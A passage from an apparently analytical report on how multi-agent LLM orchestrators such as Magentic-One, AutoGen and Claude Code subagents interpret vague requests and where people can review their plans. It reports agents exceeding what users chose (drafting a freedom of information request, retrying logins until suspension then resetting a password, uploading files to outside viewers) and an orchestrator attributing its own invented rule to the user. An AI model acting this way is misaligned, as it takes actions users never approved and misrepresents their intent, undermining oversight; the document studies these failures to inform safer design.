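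A question can also go unrecorded because the model fails to detect it. The meaning of "appropriate funds" matters far more than the branding of a snake game, yet only the snake game's document lists anything as unclear. An empty field is therefore very weak evidence that the request was clear.

This code may not match MetaGPT's latest version. DeepWisdom, the company behind MetaGPT, was asked on Product Hunt how it defines roles. It pointed to another file, role_zero.py, and mentioned "adaptable actions based on the project context".

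### What the evaluation measured

Hong and colleagues tested MetaGPT on SoftwareDev, their own collection of 70 programming tasks. They used seven tasks to compare it with other systems, including ChatDev, which also simulates a software company but has its agents talk to each other. People rated each program's executability from 1, for code that doesn't work, to 4, for flawless code. They also counted the manual corrections each program needed, such as fixing an import or a wrong class name. Each correction typically involved no more than three lines.

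| | ChatDev | MetaGPT without running its code | Full MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executability (1 to 4) | 2.25 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Manual corrections | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.83 |

The appendix gives different averages for the seven tasks, 3.9 for MetaGPT and 2.1 for ChatDev, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Over all 70 tasks, MetaGPT averaged 3.36 without running its code. In a smaller test on two tasks, an Engineer working alone scored 1.0 and needed 10 corrections. Adding a Product Manager raised the score to 2.0 and cut the corrections to 6.5. Adding an Architect and a Project Manager as well raised the score to 4.0. The requirements document seems to have helped the agents write code that ran, though two tasks provide very little evidence.

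None of this measures whether the person got the program they wanted. The appendix comes closest by describing a score of 4 as "a perfect match with expectations", but the tasks were benchmark prompts, and no client had asked for the software. Most people would also agree on what satisfies many of these prompts. "Create a snake game" leaves many details open, but nearly any snake game would be acceptable.

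Hong and colleagues compared short prompts, averaging 13 words, with detailed ones, averaging 42, on five tasks. Executability was 3.8 for the short prompts and 4.0 for the detailed ones, and the researchers concluded that simple inputs still produce good enough software. But the detailed prompts led to longer programs, at 257 lines against 178, so the extra detail evidently changed what the agents built while barely changing the score. This suggests that executability is a poor measure of interpretation, since a program based on a wrong guess about what the user wanted can run just as well as one based on the right guess.

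Hong and colleagues reported that MetaGPT scored 85.9% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, against 67% for GPT-4 alone. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, repeated the comparison with Gemini 2.0 Flash and found 93.2% for MetaGPT and 90.2% for a single agent. (They give MetaGPT's original score as 87.7%, which appears to be its result on another benchmark, MBPP.) Better models have removed most of MetaGPT's advantage on this test. However, HumanEval is a poor measure of how systems handle vague requests, because each problem comes with a description of the function and tests for it.

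### Where a person can step in

A developer can have a person fill one of MetaGPT's roles by changing one setting, "is_human=True", according to DeepWisdom's tutorial *Human Engagement*. The run then pauses whenever that role has to respond, and the person types a reply. In the tutorial's example, the person replaces a reviewer agent and comments on tests written by another agent, which then rewrites them.

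This is an opportunity for oversight, but the standard roles don't put it in the most useful place. A person who took over as Product Manager would have to write the requirements document instead of approving one. A person acting as Architect could read the document, but would then have to produce a software design. To let someone approve the interpretation, a developer would have to add a reviewer between those two roles. According to the tutorial, people must also type their replies into a terminal, which makes long ones awkward, and follow the format the software requires from a model.

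Someone could also correct the requirements document after a run. The Architect's code looks for requirements documents that have changed since the last version and updates the design to match. A person who saw "recommendation engine" at the bottom of the priorities could move it to the top and run the Architect again. But they would have to know that the file was worth opening, and by then the agents might have written the whole program. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that users find it hard to interrupt an agent midway or to choose where it should start.

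### From MetaGPT to specification-first tools

Development of the open-source framework had nearly stopped by mid-2026. beam's *Is FoundationAgents/MetaGPT still actively maintained?* (2026), an automated assessment from May, dated the last code change to 21 January and classed the project as "dying". Another tracker, RepoPilot's *Onboarding* (2026), rated it healthy in June but also found that the code had not changed for four months.

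By then, DeepWisdom had moved on to a commercial product, MetaGPT X (MGX), which it launched on 19 February 2025, according to the framework's page on PyPI, the main directory of Python software. The product, since renamed Atoms, adds a team leader agent that users can chat with alongside the product manager, architect and engineer. Atoms advertises that users can "just describe what you want, and start building". The slogan suggests that the product rarely stops for approval, but it is weak evidence of how the product works.

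Other companies have kept the requirements document but given the user a more definite role in it, an approach developers call specification-first or spec-driven. Amazon's coding tool Kiro, released in 2025, turned a request into requirements, then a design, then a list of tasks, and had the developer review each before continuing. GitHub's Spec Kit, released the same year, gave developers a separate command for each stage. Its template instructed the model to mark any point that needed clarification instead of guessing, and another command put such questions to the developer. MetaGPT had no similar way to send the questions in its "Anything UNCLEAR" field to the user.

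With these tools, a person can review the plan in the document and change the interpretation before work starts. The ledger in Microsoft's Magentic-One, by contrast, is the orchestrator's own working record of facts and plans. How well the review works depends on what the document leads the developer to consider. A developer who reads that the application will recommend funds according to risk tolerance can approve or reject that sentence, but may not think of fees unless the document mentions them as an alternative.

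## AutoGen and Magentic-One: the interpretation held in a conversation or a ledger

In MetaGPT, one agent writes down what it takes a request to mean before the others start work. AutoGen, another open-source framework from 2023, doesn't require any agent to do this. Its agents exchange messages, and whichever answers a vague request first may end up interpreting it for the rest. Researchers at Microsoft later used AutoGen to build Magentic-One, a ready-made team of agents whose orchestrator keeps a written plan and a record of progress.

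### Agents that talk to each other

*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) is built around the "conversable" agent, which can send and receive messages and builds its context from the messages it has exchanged. Its replies may come from a language model, a software tool, a person, or a mixture of these.

A basic AutoGen system has two agents. The assistant runs on a language model and proposes solutions, often as code. The user proxy represents the person. When the assistant sends a message, the user proxy can ask the person for a reply. If the person gives none, the user proxy runs any code in the message and returns the result. The developer decides how often the user proxy asks the person.

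A person who speaks through the user proxy can correct a misreading if they recognise it, but what they see may be a program. Suppose the clinic manager's assistant writes a script to pick patients for the extra sessions. Reading A favours short appointments and reading B favours long waits, but the scripts for the two might differ only in the line that sorts the list. A manager who doesn't read code would have to ask what that line does. If the developer has turned off human input, the user proxy runs the script without human review.

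Each AutoGen agent replies automatically to each message it receives until a stopping condition is met, so this conversation doesn't need a separate module to steer it. The assistant's default instructions are to fix code that produces errors and to reply "TERMINATE" once all tasks are complete. So the agent that chose an interpretation also judges whether the work is finished.

### Who speaks first

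For larger groups, AutoGen offers a GroupChatManager, which repeatedly selects an agent to speak, collects its response, and broadcasts that response to the others. The agents share one context and speak in no fixed order.

The clinic's group chat might include a scheduling agent and a records agent. If the GroupChatManager picks the scheduling agent to speak first, that agent will probably propose booking appointments, as in readings A and B. If it picks the records agent, that agent may propose checking who still needs to be seen, which leads towards reading C. The developer didn't ask either agent to interpret the goal, and the GroupChatManager only chose a speaker. But the next agent now has a concrete proposal to respond to, and may well discuss how to carry it out instead of asking whether the clinic's manager wanted it.

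The developer's choice of roles also matters here. Wu and colleagues compared two prompts for choosing the next speaker on 12 complex tasks they wrote by hand. A role-play prompt led to more successes and fewer model calls than a prompt based purely on the task, because it often led the model to take more account of the agents' roles. If speaker selection depends on roles, then in a clinic that never set up a records agent, no agent might ever propose reading C.

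A group chat has an advantage over the separately written briefs in the clinic example because every agent receives the manager's own words and could object that "cut" might refer to the length of the waits. But no agent has to object, or even state which reading it has adopted, so anyone who wants to know how the group understood the request has to infer it from the conversation.

Developers can add an agent to check the others. Wu and colleagues rebuilt OptiGuide, a system that answers questions about supply chains, with three agents. A Commander receives the user's question, a Writer produces code to answer it, and a Safeguard checks that the code is safe to run. They compared this design with a single agent that both wrote and checked the code, using 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe. The separate Safeguard raised the F1 score for identifying unsafe code, a measure that penalises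 both misses and false alarms, by 8% with GPT-4 and 35% with GPT-3.5-turbo.

That is decent evidence for giving safety checks to a separate agent. But the Safeguard doesn't check whether the Writer interpreted the question correctly. A user who asks what would happen "without supplier 1" might mean for one roastery or for all of them, and the code for either interpretation could be safe.

Another system in the AutoGen paper added a "grounding agent" that supplied the other agents with commonsense rules, such as having to pick up an object before examining it. This improved performance on simulated household tasks by about 15% on average. The grounding agent stepped in when errors began to recur, so an agent that misread a request and carried out the wrong task smoothly would not trigger it.

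### Magentic-One's two ledgers

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) makes one agent, the Orchestrator, responsible for the plan. The Orchestrator directs four workers: WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads files, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal runs them.

Magentic-One divides work among its agents by tool, whereas MetaGPT divides it by the jobs in a software company. Fourney and colleagues prefer to divide by tool because a good WebSurfer is useful for almost any task. This division also means that no worker has a job like product manager, which would involve thinking about what the user wants. WebSurfer turns each instruction into a single browser action and reports what the page then shows. The researchers compare this to telephone technical support, in which the caller can touch the computer but the technician knows what to do. ComputerTerminal doesn't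 use a language model.

The Orchestrator works in two loops. In the outer loop it writes a task ledger, which starts with four lists:

- facts that the request gives or that the Orchestrator has verified
- facts to look up, for example on the web
- facts to derive, by reasoning or by running a program
- educated guesses

The guesses let the Orchestrator use what the model remembers without presenting it as certain. The Orchestrator then reads the descriptions of its workers and writes a plan in ordinary language, assigning a worker to each step. Neither the Orchestrator nor the workers have to follow the plan exactly.

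In the inner loop, the Orchestrator answers five questions on every round and records the answers in a progress ledger:

1. Is the request fully satisfied?
2. Is the team looping or repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which agent should speak next?
5. What instruction or question should that agent receive?

The fifth answer is the worker's brief, so the Orchestrator writes many small briefs during a run, and each can differ slightly from the plan.

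If the team is looping or making no progress, the Orchestrator adds one to a stall counter. In the published experiments, it could continue while the counter was two or less. Once the counter passed two, it returned to the outer loop, considered what had gone wrong and what it had learned, and revised the ledger and the plan. After each plan update, all the agents clear their contexts and start afresh. The run ends when the Orchestrator judges the task complete or reaches a limit on time or attempts. The Orchestrator then reviews the transcript and the ledger and gives a final answer, or its best guess.

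Workers in Magentic-One probably see more of the user's request than workers given only a brief. Fourney and colleagues describe agents falling back on the ledger's guesses when they get stuck, which suggests that they can read the ledger. In the version Microsoft distributes today, the ledger opens with the user's request, copied word for word.

### The clinic's request in the ledger

If the clinic manager gave Magentic-One the message "Cut our waiting list by summer", the task ledger might look like this:

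| Part of the ledger | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Given or verified facts | The clinic has a waiting list. The manager wants it cut by summer. |
| Facts to look up | How many patients are waiting, for how long, and how much clinic time each needs |
| Facts to derive | The 40 extra hours are enough for 40 routine patients or 10 complex ones |
| Educated guesses | Some patients who didn't answer the March letter have probably recovered |
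| Plan | FileSurfer opens the list. Coder writes a program to select 40 routine patients. ComputerTerminal runs it. WebSurfer books the appointments. |

The Orchestrator chooses between A and B after the third row, where it works out that the clinic can treat 40 patients of one kind or 10 of the other, and before the fifth, where it writes a plan for the 40. The ledger has a place to guess whether patients have recovered, but no place to guess whether the manager cares more about the number of names or the length of the waits.

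An Orchestrator could still write "the manager probably wants the fewest names" under educated guesses, since what a manager wants is a fact about that manager. The prompt makes this less likely. *Microsoft Agent Framework の Magentic を試してみた ( C# ver 1.5.0 での確認 )*, a May 2026 post on Zenn, a Japanese site for programmers, includes a developer's log of one run of Microsoft's current version. The log contains only part of the prompt, but the model restates the prompt in its reasoning. According to that restatement, the model must use only the four headings and should remember that facts will typically be "specific names, dates, statistics, etc."

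In that run, the developer's test request came from someone going to the Tokyo Station area that afternoon who wanted advice on what to bring, how to spend the time and what to watch out for. The orchestrator's educated guesses covered the temperature, the chance of rain and the size of the crowds, but not why the person was going. Its plan then included finding walking routes and places to eat, which would suit a tourist better than someone with an hour between meetings.

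The orchestrator also guessed that it might be mid-October, but the log's timestamps put the run on 9 May. That mistake was easy to fix because the plan assigned an agent to look up the date, but it included no step for finding out the purpose of the trip. This was a single run on a small model, gpt-oss-20b, and a stronger model might not have left that step out.

In the clinic example, the progress ledger might not expose a wrong reading. Only its first question compares the work with the request, and the Orchestrator could reasonably answer yes under any of the three readings, since each makes the list shorter. The team would also make progress under all three, so the stall counter would stay at zero and nothing would send the Orchestrator back to its plan.

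A stall could also make the interpretation worse. Suppose the Orchestrator starts with reading A and the booking system keeps rejecting the extra sessions. Once the counter passes two, the Orchestrator looks for another approach and could choose to close files, which needs no appointments. The new plan would avoid the booking problem by changing what happens to the patients. The workers would have cleared their contexts by then, so they could notice the change only if the Orchestrator had recorded the old plan somewhere they could read it.

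### Tests with one right answer

Fourney and colleagues define a task as an input, a desired output, and a function that compares the desired output with what the system produces. The input includes a "well-specified textual description", so they weren't trying to solve the problem of vague requests. Their example is an instruction to mark every claim in a PDF as correct or incorrect.

The Magentic-One paper gives a looser example when it describes how the system helps people. A user asks for a survey and a short slide presentation of the past month's papers on AI safety. The Orchestrator plans to search for abstracts, download the relevant papers, summarise them and make the slides. Someone has to decide whether a paper on biased hiring software counts as AI safety, and whether the survey should favour influential papers or cover every area, but the plan as described starts with the search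 and has no step for these decisions.

The researchers evaluated Magentic-One on more definite tasks. GAIA, one of their three benchmarks, consists of questions whose answers a program can check by comparing them with stored text. One question asks which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. Another benchmark, AssistantBench, asks which supermarkets within two blocks of Lincoln Park in Chicago sell ready-to-eat salad for under $15. People might disagree about what counts as a ready-to-eat salad, but the benchmark stores one answer. With the better of two model combinations, Magentic-One answered 38% of GAIA's test questions correctly, compared with 92% for people. The researchers ran Magentic-One in 2024 with GPT-4o and o1-preview.

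The most direct evidence about the ledgers comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see how much it contributes. The experiment used only GPT-4o and GAIA's 165 validation questions. When the researchers replaced the Orchestrator with AutoGen's group chat mechanism, which only decides who speaks next, performance fell by 31%. Removing a worker instead reduced performance by between 21% and 39%, depending on the worker.

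The 31% figure reflects more than the loss of the two ledgers, because the replacement also removed planning, progress tracking, loop detection and explicit instructions to workers. Any of these could account for much of the difference. The experiment also can't show that ledgers help an orchestrator understand what someone wants. If every question has one accepted answer, an orchestrator that always adopts its first reading will rarely lose marks for not considering a second. Newer models may also depend less on this kind of scaffolding than GPT-4o did.

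The researchers also had GPT-4o read the logs and label the failures. The most common label was for agents repeating an approach that wasn't working, and the second was for agents marking tasks complete without enough checking. No label covers misunderstanding the user's request, which is unsurprising when the requests were well specified. But an example under the label for poor communication within the team describes repeated restarts because instructions were "too vague, leading to incorrect interpretations". Because a model wrote these summaries, they are weak evidence of how often each failure occurred, but they suggest that the Orchestrator's instructions could be unclear even when the user's request was clear.

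Fourney and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation left out user preferences and open-ended tasks, and call designing tests for these an open challenge.

### Means the user never chose

Even a request with a clear goal can leave the means open. In a handful of cases, the agents tried to get help from people outside the system. They tried to post on social media and email textbook authors, and in one case they drafted a freedom of information request to a government body. Each attempt failed, because the agents lacked the accounts or tools or because a human observer stopped them. The agents stopped trying once the developers prompted them otherwise.

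A freedom of information request might be a sensible way to get an official figure, but it takes up a civil servant's time and could attach the user's name to a formal inquiry. A user who wanted a question answered had probably not considered whether to allow that. In the terms used earlier, the user's original request had a missing constraint.

Other incidents were similar. A configuration error stopped the agents from logging in to a test website, and they kept trying until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset its password. They also accepted cookie notices and terms and conditions without consulting anyone. When the researchers removed FileSurfer for the ablation, the remaining agents looked for an online viewer to open a PDF. This was creative, as the researchers say, and it did no harm with a benchmark file. Doing the same with the clinic's list of patients could send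 medical information to a third party's website.

Fourney and colleagues don't report how often such things happened per task, or whether the idea usually came from the Orchestrator's plan, a later instruction, or a worker. This matters for oversight because a person who approved a plan to "find the figure in official sources" might not have expected the freedom of information request. The researchers recommend giving agents only the access they need and designing systems to pause for human input before costly or irreversible actions. They list deleting files, sending emails and filing forms as actions that are hard to undo.

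### From AutoGen to Microsoft Agent Framework

Microsoft has since stopped adding features to AutoGen. When it introduced the successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, it promised that AutoGen would still get bug fixes and security patches, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. Microsoft now describes the project as "community managed going forward" in the *AutoGen* README and directs new users to Agent Framework.

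Microsoft's Agent Framework includes Magentic-One's design as one of several ways to organise a team, under the name Magentic. It became stable in both Python and .NET in July 2026. Microsoft calls the orchestrator a manager. *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) explains that developers set limits on rounds, stalls and resets, and that "everything between the goal and the answer is the manager’s call."

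Microsoft's documentation from June 2026 recommends Magentic for "complex, open-ended tasks". Its standard orchestrator uses fixed prompts from the original paper unless developers replace them, but those prompts come from a system designed for well-specified tasks. Microsoft warns that nobody has tested how well Magentic performs outside the original Magentic-One design.

### Approving the plan

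Agent Framework adds plan review, which the published Magentic-One workflow lacked. When it is on, the orchestrator pauses after writing its plan so that a person can approve it or ask for a revision. Plan review is off by default in Python and on by default in .NET, though Microsoft's basic .NET example turns it off so the program can run without interruption. The Python example in the July announcement also leaves it off, so a developer who copies that example gets a system that starts work before anyone has seen the plan.

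According to Microsoft's documentation, a reviewer in December 2025 could approve the plan, reject it, or approve it with edits. By April 2026, the documentation listed only approval and revision. To revise a plan, the reviewer now sends feedback and the orchestrator writes a new one.

The orchestrator therefore has to interpret the correction too. Suppose the clinic manager reads the plan for 40 routine patients and replies, "Don't forget the people who've waited longest." The orchestrator could give all 40 hours to complex patients, or it could add just one complex patient and still report that it followed the advice. In the earlier calculation, the first choice leaves 90 people on the list and the second leaves 63. With an editable plan, the manager could have entered the number of complex patients directly.

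Each review request shows the reviewer the proposed plan, a flag for whether a stall triggered the review, and the current progress ledger, which is empty on the first review. The framework sends the four lists of facts and guesses in a separate event, along with the original request and the plan, and the developer decides whether to display that event.

Zenn's log shows the effect. The review request printed only what each agent would do, while the guess about mid-October appeared in the separate event. A reviewer who relied on the request alone would have had no reason to question the date. The program then printed "Human Review: Approved", but no human had reviewed anything. The developer had written code that approved every plan automatically, a reasonable shortcut in a test. (The run stopped without a final answer, so the log says little about what happens after approval.)

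In Microsoft's June 2026 examples, pressing Enter without typing anything approves the plan, so a busy reviewer can easily approve it without reading it.

If plan review is on, the orchestrator pauses again whenever a stall makes it replan, and shows the reviewer the new plan and the progress ledger. The clinic manager could then catch the switch from booking patients to closing files. But plan review doesn't pause for the instructions the orchestrator writes each round between plans. A developer can display those instructions as they appear, but would need another control to stop one that sends a worker to draft a freedom of information request.

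Agent Framework offers such controls. Microsoft's January 2026 documentation describes how a developer can require a person to approve each use of a particular tool, or to review a worker's output before it goes further. A developer can also build an orchestrator that asks the person for feedback when necessary.

At the clinic, requiring approval for the tool that closes files would catch reading C, because the manager would see a request to close the file of someone the clinic had never seen. Requiring approval for the booking tool would help much less in telling reading A from reading B. Under A, the manager would see 40 reasonable requests to book patients who need appointments, and none would mention the 20 people who had waited longest.

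## Orchestrators that brief subagents with separate contexts

Every agent in an AutoGen group chat reads the user's message. In many newer products, including Claude Code, each subagent starts with an empty conversation and reads little beyond what the orchestrator writes for it. The clinic example assumed this design, since the worker that closed 25 files worked from a brief and never saw the manager's six-word message.

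### What a subagent starts with

In Claude Code, the main agent creates a subagent by calling a tool named Agent. According to the blog series *Navigating Claude Code*, the subagent doesn't receive the earlier conversation. The main agent can give it information only through the text of the tool call, and gets information back only through its final response. The subagent also has a system prompt, standing instructions that exist before the request arrives. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends using subagents to keep clutter out of the main conversation.

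Lecture slides from UT Austin give two reasons for separate contexts besides saving space. A separate context lets a builder give each agent a distinct role, such as searching or editing. It also helps a reviewer judge an implementation it didn't choose, because it can criticise the choice without contradicting its own work.

That second benefit could extend to interpretation, but only if the reviewer has the person's original request. The same condition applies to the guard that She and colleagues designed.

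Separate contexts also allow parallel work. Moonshot's open-source coding tool, Kimi Code, runs up to 128 subagents at once by default, according to *MS-Eval*. But Anthropic warned in 2025 that multi-agent systems were a poor fit for tasks where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other. A vague goal makes almost any task more like this, because every subagent then needs to know what the person wanted.

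This design hides interpretive choices more completely than the others covered so far, because it filters information in both directions. Suppose the worker under reading C notices that the post office returned nine of the 25 contact letters undelivered. The orchestrator asked it for the number of files closed and the new list total. If the worker reports only those, the orchestrator never learns about the returned letters, which might have changed its reading. The worker might also have objected if it had been given the message. Someone could still find the returned letters in the trace, but only if they had a reason to check it.

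### What current products pass on

Anthropic published the prompt for its research system's lead agent in 2025. According to a third-party summary by jc-aiwiki, the prompt requires every brief to include relevant background, key questions and suggested starting points, as well as the elements mentioned earlier, such as an objective and clear boundaries. The summary doesn't list the person's own words as a requirement. A lead agent could quote them as background, but a paraphrase would also satisfy the prompt.

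The lead agent must also write the final report itself, so the agent that interpreted the question decides how to present the findings.

The same prompt told the lead agent that no clarifications would be available and that it should use its best judgment instead of asking the user questions. This is understandable in a service that works unattended, but it means the agent has to guess what the user meant whenever a request is ambiguous. Subagents couldn't easily raise doubts midway either, because the lead agent waited for each batch to finish and couldn't steer them in the meantime. Anthropic's account of the system includes no step where the user approves the plan.

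Claude Code gives the person more chances to step in. In its optional plan mode, the main agent explores the files without changing anything, proposes a plan and waits for approval. It writes its briefs for subagents after that, so a clinic manager might approve "fill the extra sessions from the waiting list" and never see that the main agent later told a subagent to pick one-hour appointments first.

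According to Anthropic's documentation from early 2026, a subagent running in the foreground could ask the user a clarifying question. If one running in the background tried, the call failed and the subagent carried on. Any subagent can end its work and return a question in its final response, leaving the main agent to answer it or pass it on. Claude Code also has "forks", subagents that start with a copy of the whole conversation. A builder can use a fork to give a subagent the original request, but the context will be longer.

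Users can also define their own subagents. Anthropic explains that each is a file with a name, a description, a list of tools, a model and a system prompt. The description has a large influence because Claude automatically delegates to a custom subagent when a task matches it, according to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*. If somebody at the clinic had defined a subagent that "closes inactive patient files", the manager's message might trigger it and make the main agent more likely to choose reading C. But these files are written before the request, so a person can read them in advance, much like the method library of a classical HTN planner.

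The list of tools is also a safeguard. Anthropic's example is a document reviewer that can read and search files but can't modify them. Such limits, like the approvals for individual tools in Agent Framework, could block reading C but wouldn't separate A from B.

Kimi Code's main agent has two delegation tools: Agent, for subtasks of different kinds, and AgentSwarm, for many subtasks of the same kind. With AgentSwarm, the main agent's misreading of a goal can reach every subagent. If it sends 25 subagents to close one file each, all 25 act on the same interpretation, so their agreement isn't evidence that the interpretation was right.

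*MS-Eval* ran Kimi Code with its own rules and no human involvement. Besides the self-contained briefs mentioned earlier, it required subagents to return concise summaries, and it gave the main agent no tool for asking the user a question. In one variant, the main agent had to call a Planner subagent before doing anything else. This planning stage produces a plan for the main agent, and no person approves it.

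Builders can give agents a way to ask the user questions. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework for personal assistants in which a model writes a graph of subtasks and an ordinary scheduler runs it. The harness has built-in mechanisms for agents to ask the user for clarification and to request permission before risky actions.

They also point out that an orchestrator can lose part of the user's request. When a long conversation fills the context, many systems replace the older part with a summary. If the summary drops a limit that the user stated at the start, the agent gets no error message and continues without it. An orchestrator would then write its later briefs from an incomplete version of the request.

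### AOrchestra's four-part subagent

Research systems show more exactly what an orchestrator controls when it creates a worker. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, define any agent as four parts,

Φ = (*I*, *C*, *T*, *M*).

*I* is the instruction, including the current objective and what counts as success. *C* is the context the orchestrator selects, *T* is the set of tools, and *M* is the model. For the clinic's first brief, *I* would be the instruction to book 40 one-hour patients before 1 June, *C* the waiting list, *T* the booking system, and *M* perhaps a cheap model, since the job looks simple.

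The orchestrator can only delegate, by filling in the four parts, or finish, by giving an answer. It also writes out its reasoning with each delegation, but the reasoning isn't one of the four parts, so the subagent doesn't see it.

Ruan and colleagues tested the selected context on 50 questions from GAIA, the benchmark used for Magentic-One. The system answered 48 correctly when the orchestrator chose what to pass on, 43 when it passed on no context and 42 when it passed on everything. The difference of five or six questions is small, but it fits the usual argument for short contexts.

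Ruan and colleagues' test probably doesn't show how well subagents manage without the original question. They changed only the context field, and their GAIA prompt has a separate slot for the original question, marked "for reference". The prompt for command-line tasks has the same slot, but the prompt for software repair doesn't, so subagents repairing software depend on the orchestrator's account of the bug.

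In one GAIA run, an orchestrator's own interpretation became part of the question. The original question was how many of the twelve jade zodiac animals in a set that the Metropolitan Museum of Art exhibited in 2015 "have a hand visible". The wording leaves unclear whether a paw counts.

| Attempt | What the orchestrator wrote |
|---|---|
| 1 | A hand means fingers or a hand structure, and "purely animal paws/hooves" don't count |
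| 2 | Claws with a hand-like structure count |
| 5 | "Paws clearly acting as hands" count |
| 7 | The question itself "specifies" that purely animal paws and hooves don't count |

By the seventh attempt, the orchestrator was attributing its own definition from the first attempt to the user. It then sent a subagent to check whether any of the eleven figures other than the snake had paws or hooves that would disqualify them. The subagent's prompt also included the original question, so the subagent could have noticed that the question contained no such rule. The orchestrator finally answered 11, which matched the stored answer, so the run counted as a success. Ruan and colleagues present it as one, with good reason, since the orchestrator recovered from several failed searches. But the score would have been the same if the orchestrator had never invented the rule.

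Ruan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to act as an AOrchestra orchestrator by imitating Gemini 3 Flash. They had Gemini orchestrate tasks from a set called TaskCraft, collected about 2,000 records of its decisions, and trained Qwen3-8B to make the recorded decision in each situation. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GAIA rose from 57% to 68%, and it made 56% more attempts. A second method leaves the model unchanged and aims for better results at lower cost. In this method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed past runs and rewrote the orchestrator's instructions over five rounds.

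### Checking the plan's form

*HTN-Orchestrate* checks its orchestrators' plans but doesn't train the orchestrators. Its Planner splits a task into subtasks and records which subtasks need the results of others. Before accepting a split, the system checks that the subtasks together cover the parent task and that the dependencies contain no cycle. If either check fails, the Planner revises the split.

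The plan would contain a cycle if choosing the patients had to wait for the booked dates and booking had to wait for the choice of patients, and neither subtask could start. Coverage would fail if, for example, the plan chose 40 patients but had no subtask for booking them.

Either check could prevent a failed run, but neither will catch a misreading of the manager's message. A plan to find the 25 people who didn't reply and then close their files contains no cycle, and it covers the task of cutting the list if closing files is an acceptable way to cut it. Someone or something must decide what the parent task means before coverage can be judged.

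The system passes on more of the original request than most. Each part of the plan that is ready for work goes to a local orchestrator, along with the original task and an objective for that part. Researchers receive the original constraints, and a verifier has to list every requirement as answered or missing. A verifier at the clinic could notice that a plan would finish in September although the manager wrote "by summer", but it would find it harder to notice that a plan broke a limit the manager never wrote down.

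*HTN-Orchestrate* also delays some decisions until it has results to base them on. For one question, the Planner waited until research had identified the four people who wrote a 1993 game supplement, then wrote a subtask to find which of them had written a children's book. If the plan makes no progress, the Planner can rebuild it once, keeping the evidence. Deferring decisions could help with a vague goal, because reading B might occur to an orchestrator that saw the waiting times before it planned. But the orchestrator would have to treat the meaning of the request as still open, and closing 25 files without trouble would not trigger a rebuild here, just as it would not count as a stall in Magentic-One.

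### Rewarding the decomposition

In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, the planner first produces the fixed decomposition described earlier, without looking at the workers. A separate program, the matcher, then estimates how well the available workers suit each subtask, without revealing which workers they are. In its second stage, the planner uses those estimates to choose how to do each subtask, for example with one worker, with several whose answers the system combines, or with a debate between workers.

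The two stages make it possible to reward the decomposition separately. For each training task, the planner produces eight decompositions and, for each of those, eight ways of organising the workers. The system runs all 64 plans and scores the results. If *Q̄ⱼ* is the average score of the eight runs that share decomposition *j*, that decomposition's advantage is

*Aⱼ* = *Q̄ⱼ* − (the average of *Q̄* over all eight decompositions).

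Training makes decompositions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The learned decomposition seems to matter more than the choice of teamwork. When the researchers kept the decomposition but gave every subtask to a single worker, the average score over eight benchmarks fell only from 51.5 to 50.4.

What the planner learns depends on how the system computes the score. For all but one source of training tasks, a program checks the result and scores it 1 or 0. If the clinic's message were a training task and the program checked only whether the list had become shorter, readings A, B and C would all score 1. Every advantage would then be zero, and the planner would learn nothing about which reading to prefer.

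Suppose the checker passes any list of 75 names or fewer, and that of the eight decompositions, four follow A, two follow B and two follow C. Those that follow A or C pass and those that follow B fail, so the average is 0.75. Each decomposition that follows A or C gets an advantage of +0.25, and each that follows B gets −0.75. Whatever the manager wanted, the planner becomes more likely to book the quick appointments or close files, and less likely to treat the people who have waited longest, because whoever wrote the checker made that value judgment.

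### Would a better score teach an orchestrator to find the intended reading?

AOrchestra has the same limitation in a different form. Its stated objective is to maximise

E[1{Success(*G*)} − *λ* · Cost],

where *G* is the user's goal, 1{Success(*G*)} is 1 if the system achieves it and 0 if not, and *λ* sets how much cost matters. The formula refers to the user's goal, but in the experiments success means passing a benchmark's tests or matching its stored answer. Imitating Gemini's decisions doesn't add information about what a user meant either, and a copied orchestrator will tend to copy Gemini's habits of interpretation too.

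These signals can still reward good interpretation. Benchmark questions are loosely worded too, and an orchestrator that takes "hand" in an odd sense will lose marks. Training on many such questions should improve its grasp of what people usually mean. The exception in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* goes a little further by rewarding the planner for filling gaps in a request. On TravelPlanner, a set of trip-planning tasks, the planner gets partial credit for meeting commonsense constraints that users don't have to state, such as not sending a traveller to the same restaurant twice. But TravelPlanner supplies only 225 of the 3,785 training tasks, or about 6%, and its commonsense rules are the same for every traveller.

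A vague request is harder because two people can send the same words and want different things. In the earlier calculation, two thirds of the managers who write "cut our waiting list" want A and one third want B. If training gave the orchestrator 1 for choosing the reading each manager wanted and 0 for choosing the other, always choosing A would score 2/3 on average and always choosing B would score 1/3. Training would therefore teach the orchestrator to always choose A, which is wrong for the third of managers who want B.

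To do better, the orchestrator would have to ask what the user meant. If asking lowers the score by *k* and always gets a truthful answer, it scores 1 − *k*, which beats guessing whenever *k* is below 1/3. None of the three systems could learn to ask, because their orchestrators have no action for it. So besides a better score, training would need requests that mean different things from different people, and an orchestrator with a way to find out which meaning is intended.

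### How much authority a brief carries

A subagent that notices something odd in its brief still has to decide how far to trust the brief, and model developers have written rules about this. Anthropic's constitution, the January 2026 document that sets out how Claude should behave, covers cases where Claude directs copies of itself. The orchestrating copy acts as an operator (a business or person that builds something on Claude) or user towards each subagent. It should treat what the subagents return as information rather than instructions.

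A brief therefore has roughly the same authority as a message from the clinic manager, and the subagent should give it similar benefit of the doubt. This is usually sensible, since a system whose workers questioned every instruction would get little done. But it also gives the orchestrator's guess the same authority as something the manager decided.

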